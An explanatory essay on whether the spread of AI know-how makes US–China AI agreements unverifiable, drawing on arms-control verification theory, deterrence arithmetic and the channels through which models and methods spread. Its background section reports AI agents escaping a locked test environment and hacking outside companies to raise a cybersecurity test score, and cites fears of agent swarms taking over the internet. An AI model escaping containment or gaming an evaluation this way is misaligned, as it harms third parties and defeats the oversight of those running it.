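# Whether the rapid spread of AI know-how makes international AI agreements unverifiable

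## Background: AI models, computing power and proposals for an agreement

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states promise to limit how they build or use it. Verification is how each party checks whether the others are keeping that promise. Some critics argue that no AI agreement could be verified, because algorithms and trained models spread so fast and leave so little trace that a state could cheat undetected. Supporters of verification answer that advanced AI still needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and track even if they cannot track ideas. Assessing these arguments requires some knowledge of how companies make AI models and what the United States and China had promised each other by December 2026.

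### What goes into an advanced model

An AI model of the kind in dispute is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or computer code as numbers, performs billions of multiplications and additions, and produces an answer. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are learned during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

Developers need algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the method for training it. They need data, which for a language model means trillions of words of text along with exercises and worked examples. They also need chips, and staff who can keep a training run of several months from going wrong, a skill people learn mostly by doing it. Algorithms and data can be downloaded across borders, and skilled staff can take their knowledge with them when they move. Chips are physical goods that only a few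 companies can make, and in the quantities that matter they fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a small town. The dispute about verification stems from this difference between chips and the other inputs.

Training a language model starts with random weights. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the data. Later stages of training use human feedback and problems with checkable answers. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, which doesn't change the weights.

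Engineers give the size of a training run as a total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total measures work done, in the way that an odometer measures distance. Many chips can reach it in a month and fewer chips can reach the same total in a year. A common rule of thumb puts it at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens),

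since each token costs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections.

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the practical rate, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta ran up to 16,000 of them together, which would cut the time to a little over two months.

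Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token. The Llama weights take up around 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a compressed version runs on one server with eight chips. Serving millions of users takes many more chips, but running a single copy does not require a facility like the one that trained the model.

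### Why short leads became an argument for agreements

A country whose AI companies were ten years ahead of everyone else's could slow down alone and still have years to test and secure its models before a rival caught up. A lead of months leaves much less time. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops for a year, while the follower carries on at its old speed. The follower draws level halfway through the pause and is six months ahead by the end of it. Any dangerous capability the leader was worried about arrives at most six months later than it would have done, and the more cautious country is no longer in front. Restraint by the leader alone can therefore delay such a capability only by the length of its lead. The basic case for a shared commitment is that a pause both countries keep delays it by the full length of the pause.

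The simple calculation assumes that the follower advances independently of the leader, which may be only partly true. A follower that keeps up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or training on its models' outputs will have less to copy once the leader stops. In that case, one country's restraint would achieve somewhat more than the calculation implies.

The American lead over China looks short in models and longer in chips. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).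 Bessent was defending American export controls at the time, so he was an interested party. But if both reports are roughly right, know-how (the ideas, code, skill and trained models that let someone build or run AI) has spread much faster than the capacity to make the hardware.

Competing companies face the same problem as competing countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) borrows its title from the textbook case in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, adds a reason why partial agreements disappoint: if even one major developer stays out, almost as much of the risk remains. Leicht makes the point in a joint interview, Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

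Critics of agreements draw the opposite lesson from the same fast catch-up. If rivals close a gap in months because know-how leaks, then many people already have the know-how to break a promise, stored on drives and in heads that no inspector can search. A short lead also makes being deceived more dangerous, because a state that keeps its word while the other side cheats could fall behind before it finds out. It therefore has good reason not to sign unless it expects to detect cheating quickly. On this view, fast spread makes a shared promise both more necessary and harder to check. The objection looks strong against a promise not to study some algorithm, but it is much less obvious that it also defeats a promise about what happens inside a building with 16,000 chips.

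### Calls to slow down, and what governments agreed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, these arguments spread beyond the specialist literature. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to "pace" AI development, and "pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately slowing the improvement of the most advanced AI.

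By 29 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed an open letter about pacing AI progress, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed. In the text that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask for a slowdown. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, treats the tools as largely a matter of verification and calls the science of verification "nascent", with no clarity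 yet on what is technically possible.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI incident suggested to Amodei that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei did not propose halting training. The aim was to give companies enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, in three steps:

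1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

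Amodei described the first step as the key to verifying any commitment to pace, and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The comparison works for a company that admits evaluators, but much less well for a state that might run a second, secret project, since no evaluator would work there. In discussing the third step, Amodei acknowledged that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge.

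Amodei also wrote in the essay that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan reported. President Donald Trump had already played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

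It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese reply was aimed at pacing and how much at the chip restrictions. Singer took it as a rejection of slowing down, but thought it probably reflected the geopolitics of the moment and could change if Chinese companies saw catastrophic risks emerging in their own models. There was already some sign of official worry, as the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

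Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first concrete results. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two items and also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that is not in Xinhua's list.

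The White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Such a hotline depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents, and gives neither a way to check on the other. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted to limit expectations and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

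The two governments added a little to this in November. Bessent said on 10 November that they expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Another report on the speech, ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), said the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the rule Bessent announced on military operations is the only specific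 limit to emerge from the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

As of 5 December 2026, no agreement limiting AI development is in force between the United States and China. Their presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

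Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons given (authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, safe AI is possible) mostly support "undesirable". Amodei nevertheless repeated the September proposal that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and praised the incident hotline as a step towards that coordination. The essay also proposes speed limits in American law to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

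A slower pace of AI development could well be harder to verify than a halt, though it may be politically easier to ask of a rival. An inspector enforcing a halt only has to find a large training run, because any such run is a violation. Under a speed limit, the inspector also has to work out whether the run was permitted.

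## The argument in premises, and what makes an agreement verifiable

Whether a treaty imposes a halt or a speed limit, an inspector needs something to inspect. Critics of AI agreements say that nothing suitable exists. No single critic lays the argument out in full, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI capability depends on know-how.
2. Know-how spreads fast.
3. It spreads without a visible trace.
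4. An agreement is verifiable only if the parties can detect what it forbids.
5. Nothing visible, computing power included, stands in for know-how for long.

Therefore no agreement limiting AI is verifiable.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, a treaty that forbids states to develop or share a certain training method is unverifiable, because no inspector would see a researcher work the method out on a whiteboard. But a treaty could instead forbid training runs above a certain size, and premises 1 to 3 have no bearing on whether a training run leaves a trace. So premises 1 to 4 support the conclusion only for agreements about knowledge, and extending it to all agreements requires premise 5.

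Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because bomb-making know-how was already hard to contain when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was agreed in 1968. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1963 American intelligence estimate that called the plutonium route to a bomb "a well-marked trail". Under the treaty, inspectors monitored nuclear material instead of know-how. States without nuclear weapons could produce plutonium and enriched uranium, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check that they used the material peacefully.

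The words "for long" in premise 5 also matter, because a critic may mean that nobody can check chips even today, or only that chips will soon stop being a good guide to capability. The milder claim limits how long an agreement can last, but a six-year treaty is still verifiable if the parties can check it for all six years.

### What the critics claim

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping recent statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They object to what they call "count-and-cap" logic, in which states agree on a ceiling for some weapon and inspectors count the weapons. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model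 can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case. States compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and according to Dodge and Hochberg none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

The example of the brief and the phishing campaign is a good objection to a treaty about how states use a model, but it doesn't show that inspectors would miss the training of a new one. The claim about inputs would show that if it were right, but it covers four very different inputs. Inspectors can't count talent in any useful way, and weights are easy to copy, but chips and electricity are physical. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about chips consists mostly of leaks in export controls. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misrepresented the destination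 of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Leaks like this occur when the buyer wants to evade the rule and no inspector has a right to visit the buyer's premises. They show that smuggling is a risk, but they are a poor test of a treaty under which both sides open their data centres to inspectors.

Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to tighten its controls on those same inputs, including "the chips already in the wild", and cite estimates that the West's hold over them has a half-life of five to ten years. It is hard to see how an agency could control chips already in circulation without finding out where they are. They could reply that denial is useful even when it leaks, whereas a treaty is dangerous if the other side cheats. That is a reason to prefer export controls to a treaty, but it doesn't make chips impossible to inspect. (A note to the article discloses that Anthropic's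 Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which the authors then edited.)

Much of the article makes claims that are separate from the claim about inspection, though easy to confuse with it. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also think any slowdown would favour China because China is behind. Both claims could be true even if a treaty were easy to check, and an expectation of cheating is the usual reason for wanting inspectors.

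Their main historical example has the same problem. Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but this was a failure of enforcement, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other parties knew and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite British and French records in which officials judged that the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted.

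AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a narrower argument. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that nobody else can easily get. AI has no such "excludable" input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms may reduce the need for them. The article recommends standards bodies modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization and does not claim that all governance will fail.

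This argument is about keeping AI away from countries that lack it. A pact between two states that both have advanced AI doesn't require denying it to either of them. In 1922, several great powers could build battleships, and they still limited them by treaty.

AI Frontiers also points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI increases gradually. This may make AI limits easier to verify, because a small hidden project would bring only a small advantage. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of one hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less under the higher limit. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a breakthrough to superintelligence could make the advantage from AI all-or-nothing too.

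Lamberth and Scharre are the mildest of the sceptics. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they call AI arms control "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances". They write mainly about military uses, where a missile with AI guidance may look exactly like one without it. They suggest four ways to address this: intrusive inspections, limits on visible features such as size and payload, rules about how a system behaves, and limits on computing hardware. The weakness of inspections is that an army could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre think continuous monitoring, or building the restriction into the hardware, might one day solve this.

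Premise 4 is about the chance of catching a violation, which depends partly on how long the violation takes. A software update takes minutes, while building a missile or training a large model takes months.

### How much detection is enough

Premise 4 requires that the parties "can detect" a violation. That could mean any of three things:

- Certain detection: every violation comes to light, however small.
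- Timely detection: the parties will probably discover a serious violation while they can still respond to it.
- Deterrent detection: the chance of discovery is high enough that a state does better by complying.

If verification required certainty, hardly any arms treaty would count as verifiable. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States signed the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of Soviet and American missiles, knowing that Moscow could hide some violations. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification for AI.

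Timely detection is more demanding for AI than for missiles. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if monitors find a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, they have found it too late to act on the warning. A state caught with an extra missile can destroy it in front of witnesses, but if it deletes an extra model, nobody else will know whether it kept a copy.

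The deterrent standard can be put as a formula. Suppose a state that complies gets nothing extra. If it cheats undetected it gains G, if it is caught it loses L, and the chance of being caught is p. Its expected result from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is above zero when G is greater than p × (G + L), so cheating pays only if

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 1/4. A monitoring system that caught only 30 percent of violations would still deter cheating, because the expected result of cheating would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

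Here p is the chance of discovery over the whole violation, so it grows the longer the violation lasts. If monitors have a 5 percent chance each month of noticing a secret training run, and the months are independent, their chance over six months is about 26 percent, just above the threshold. If the run takes only three months, the chance falls to 14 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile.

The political claims about cheating affect the values of G and L. If a secret project could bring lasting supremacy, G might be 30 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise to 91 percent. If the other parties would do nothing about a violation, L is zero and nothing short of certain detection will deter cheating, which is roughly what happened with Versailles. So Dodge and Hochberg may well be right that AI is too valuable, or Western governments too irresolute, for a treaty to hold. On this account,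 though, they have shown only that a treaty would need very good monitoring and credible penalties, which leaves open whether such monitoring exists.

False alarms also raise the threshold, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If a compliant state has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly punished with the same loss L, the threshold in the example rises from 25 to 32.5 percent.

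Coe and Vaynman derive a fuller condition for a relationship that continues over many periods. Leaving aside the discount they apply to future benefits, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × B − k.

λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ (tau) is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the agreement creates, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance or withdraw as a punishment. B is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected net gain.

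With S = 4, B = 20 and k = 0.5, figures chosen only for illustration, monitors need to notice the secret effort about 8 percent of the time if it has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in each period. If that chance is 10 percent, they need to notice it about 31 percent of the time. In this example, doubling the chance of success nearly quadruples the monitoring required, which is worrying because AI advances quickly.

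### Three inspections or seven

Engineers can estimate the chance of detection, but G and L depend on what governments fear and what they are prepared to do. The 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, which Daley recounts, depended partly on this kind of judgment. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both superpowers accepted that inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept.

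Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments left 20 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would give a 15 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would give 35 percent. With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold for deterrence is 25 percent, so seven visits would deter cheating and three would not. But a government that believed L was 9 would put the threshold at 10 percent. Three visits would then be enough, and it could accept Khrushchev's offer. Better seismographs would have reduced the number of ambiguous tremors, but they would not have settled which government was right about the penalty.

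The two sides never closed the gap between three and seven, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

American opponents of a complete ban also had a genuine technical worry that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and any other traces the digging left. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and rejected a ban if any chance of cheating remained. Supporters stressed how difficult concealment would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. A critic who calls an AI agreement unverifiable may only mean that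 it would leave more doubt than they would accept.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Washington's seven inspections could also have been used for espionage. Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces (the security requirement). No treaty is possible if even the least monitoring that would deter cheating reveals too much to be safe.

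In their model, if openness carried no such risk, the parties could always find a workable level of monitoring, and it would never have to be perfect. This result assumes that a state can make a forbidden activity visible by allowing enough access. That is reasonable for factories and stockpiles, and probably for data centres, but not for ideas in people's heads, so the critics' argument still holds for agreements about knowledge.

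Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, and Britain resisted inspections because it didn't want anyone to know that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

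By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown at the time, and the inspections could have helped it do so. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Likewise, a state that keeps inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run, or only its military work.

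The United States first proposed INF inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. The negotiators solved this problem by giving inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. These cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them rather than drawing them at random.

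### Technologies with civilian uses

The technology partly determines whether inspectors can learn what they need without learning everything else. Vaynman and Volpe sort military technologies by whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies this way, splitting some into periods because these traits changed over time.

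| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, artillery, armoured vehicles: states watch from outside or restrict inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: close inspection of a narrow range of activities | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

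Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right cell, which they call a "dead zone", and predict that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian AI systems will probably look the same from outside, and that any difference will lie in code that states won't show to rivals. They suggest regulating what states do with AI, although this would mean discovering violations only after the damage is done.

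Their forecast is persuasive for a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. It is less persuasive for a treaty that limits all large training runs, whatever their purpose, because inspectors would not have to tell military and civilian AI apart. Cold War treaties took a similar approach, limiting whole classes of missile because inspectors would have struggled to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre likewise suggest banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones.

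Such a rule can block valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised forces much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that the economic loss might have been too great. A broad limit on training would similarly stop or slow the training of models for medicine and business.

It would not remove the problem of secrecy either. One data centre may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they are. Daley notes that a rival could also learn from this information how fast the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Vaynman and Volpe's history does not directly test whether states would accept such inspections,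 because their data exclude components such as microprocessors. They observe that no international agreements limit the technologies they excluded, but they think states had little to gain from limiting most of them.

A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. By contrast, as satellites became more versatile, it grew harder to know whether one could attack another, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

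### How states have inspected in practice

Three short studies from a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 give a broader view. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight, not even an obligation to report or consult. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, the most of any decade, and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

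States evidently sign many agreements they have no formal means of checking. The Uppsala team attributes the decline of verification to politics and thinks states build lasting inspection systems when they have much to lose from undetected cheating. If so, the scarcity of recent examples is weak evidence that verification is technically impossible, and better evidence that an AI treaty would be hard to negotiate now.

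*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international body nearly half the time. International bodies also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

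Many treaties also rely on national technical means, a state's own methods of monitoring another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. In the data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with these methods and all seven that forbid concealment come from two-country treaties. A pact between the United States and China would therefore have more precedents for mutual inspection and a promise not to hide activities from satellites than for a new international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such an agency for a treaty with many members, but they expect trouble staffing it because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

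The third study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, but the Biological Weapons Convention's low score clearly can't reflect a lack of danger. The team thinks political conditions better explain such exceptions to the link between risk and verification.

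Vaynman and Volpe would put more weight on biotechnology itself, which is hard to tell apart from legitimate industry and found throughout the economy. The disagreement matters for AI, which has both features. If the technology was decisive, AI agreements are likely to be hard to verify too, but if politics was decisive, a change in relations between governments could make much closer inspection possible. Daley gives some weight to both, arguing that the physical structure of biotechnology made the politics harder and that talks on inspections also failed over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

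### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better tools for detecting violations may make an AI agreement harder to reach, because the analysis that spots a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the data a state hands over to prove its compliance. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A state that fears this provides less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt. The other side's domestic critics then demand more access, which makes the original fear worse.

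Two Cold War cases test for the effect, and neither shows it. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites with making the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement possible after the missile freeze had failed, though Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the missiles' move into silos. Satellites exposed many secrets whether or not anyone signed a treaty, so signing revealed little more. The INF sensor helped because it checked one fact about each missile and revealed very little else.

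So better monitoring makes agreement harder only when it reveals secrets faster than it reveals violations. A device that reports only "banned" or "not banned" reveals violations without revealing secrets, but software that searches detailed logs of a data centre's activity may reveal both. Daley proposes designing monitoring for "filterability", which means the inspected state could confirm exactly what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six limited verification tasks. Daley calls it "conjecture" that the approach would work against a hostile government.

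Part of Daley's worry has no close parallel in the INF case. An analyst could learn about as much from a factory-gate reading ten years later as on the day it was taken, whereas a more capable AI system might extract information from old data-centre logs that nobody can extract now. A state deciding whether to share its logs therefore has to guess what its rival's future models will be able to infer from them. Deleting the logs after each check would reduce the risk but would also destroy evidence that inspectors might need if they later suspected a violation.

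## What spreads, how fast and how visibly

Premises 2 and 3, that know-how spreads fast and leaves no visible trace, don't distinguish between the ways a developer can acquire it. A developer can catch up with its rivals in at least five ways: reading what they publish, hiring their staff, obtaining their weights, training on their models' answers, or working out the same methods alone. These channels differ in speed, and most are visible to somebody, though seldom to a treaty inspector.

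### Ideas, people and rediscovery

A published method reaches every competent laboratory within days, and nobody can take it back. Using the method takes longer, because engineers have to rebuild it and find settings that suit their own models. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model. Within weeks other groups had reproduced parts of the method on small models.

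Anyone can see a publication, but what readers do with it usually stays private. Some of it surfaces later. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists used more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents to work out how Chinese developers use American models. A state breaking a treaty would presumably tell its researchers to stop publishing, but their silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret. Leading AI companies already keep most of their methods to themselves, so silence from them would reveal less.

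Some knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed, is never written down. It spreads when people change employer, which takes months of recruiting and rebuilding. Job moves leave records with employers, tax offices and visa authorities. Governments can restrict future moves, but they can't make an engineer forget what they already know. Staff can also take documents with them. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with uploading more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account over about a year. The uploads left a trace, but nobody stopped them at the time.

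Rediscovery is the hardest channel to observe, because nothing passes between the two laboratories, and also the hardest to prove. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to match its score, which matches the release date of o1-preview. DeepSeek may have found the method mostly by itself, helped by knowing that one existed. American agencies say that it also trained on American models' answers. An outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed. Rediscovery does require experiments, though, which need chips when run at scale.

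### Released and stolen weights

Weights spread fastest. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a model called Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry in under 40 minutes.

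An open release spreads model weights quickly and publicly, and it is permanent. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Released weights also cross borders in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

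A thief who keeps the weights private leaves a trace only on the victim's network, where an unusually large transfer might set off an alarm. A foreign inspector would see no sign of the theft. This kind of theft is the critics' best example because it is both fast and nearly invisible.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model questions and trains its own model on the good answers. This can take very little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne.

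In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory to the industry, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

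The advisory also describes how the developers get around American companies' blocks on customers in China. They buy access through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", or through resellers whose systems strip out information about the user. Teams share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Software switches to another route when a company blocks one, and other software checks whether the answers have got worse, in case the company is tampering with them.

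Chinese officials had already defended distillation. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and the three agencies also call it legitimate in research. The narrower complaint is that the companies broke the terms of service and disguised who they were. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

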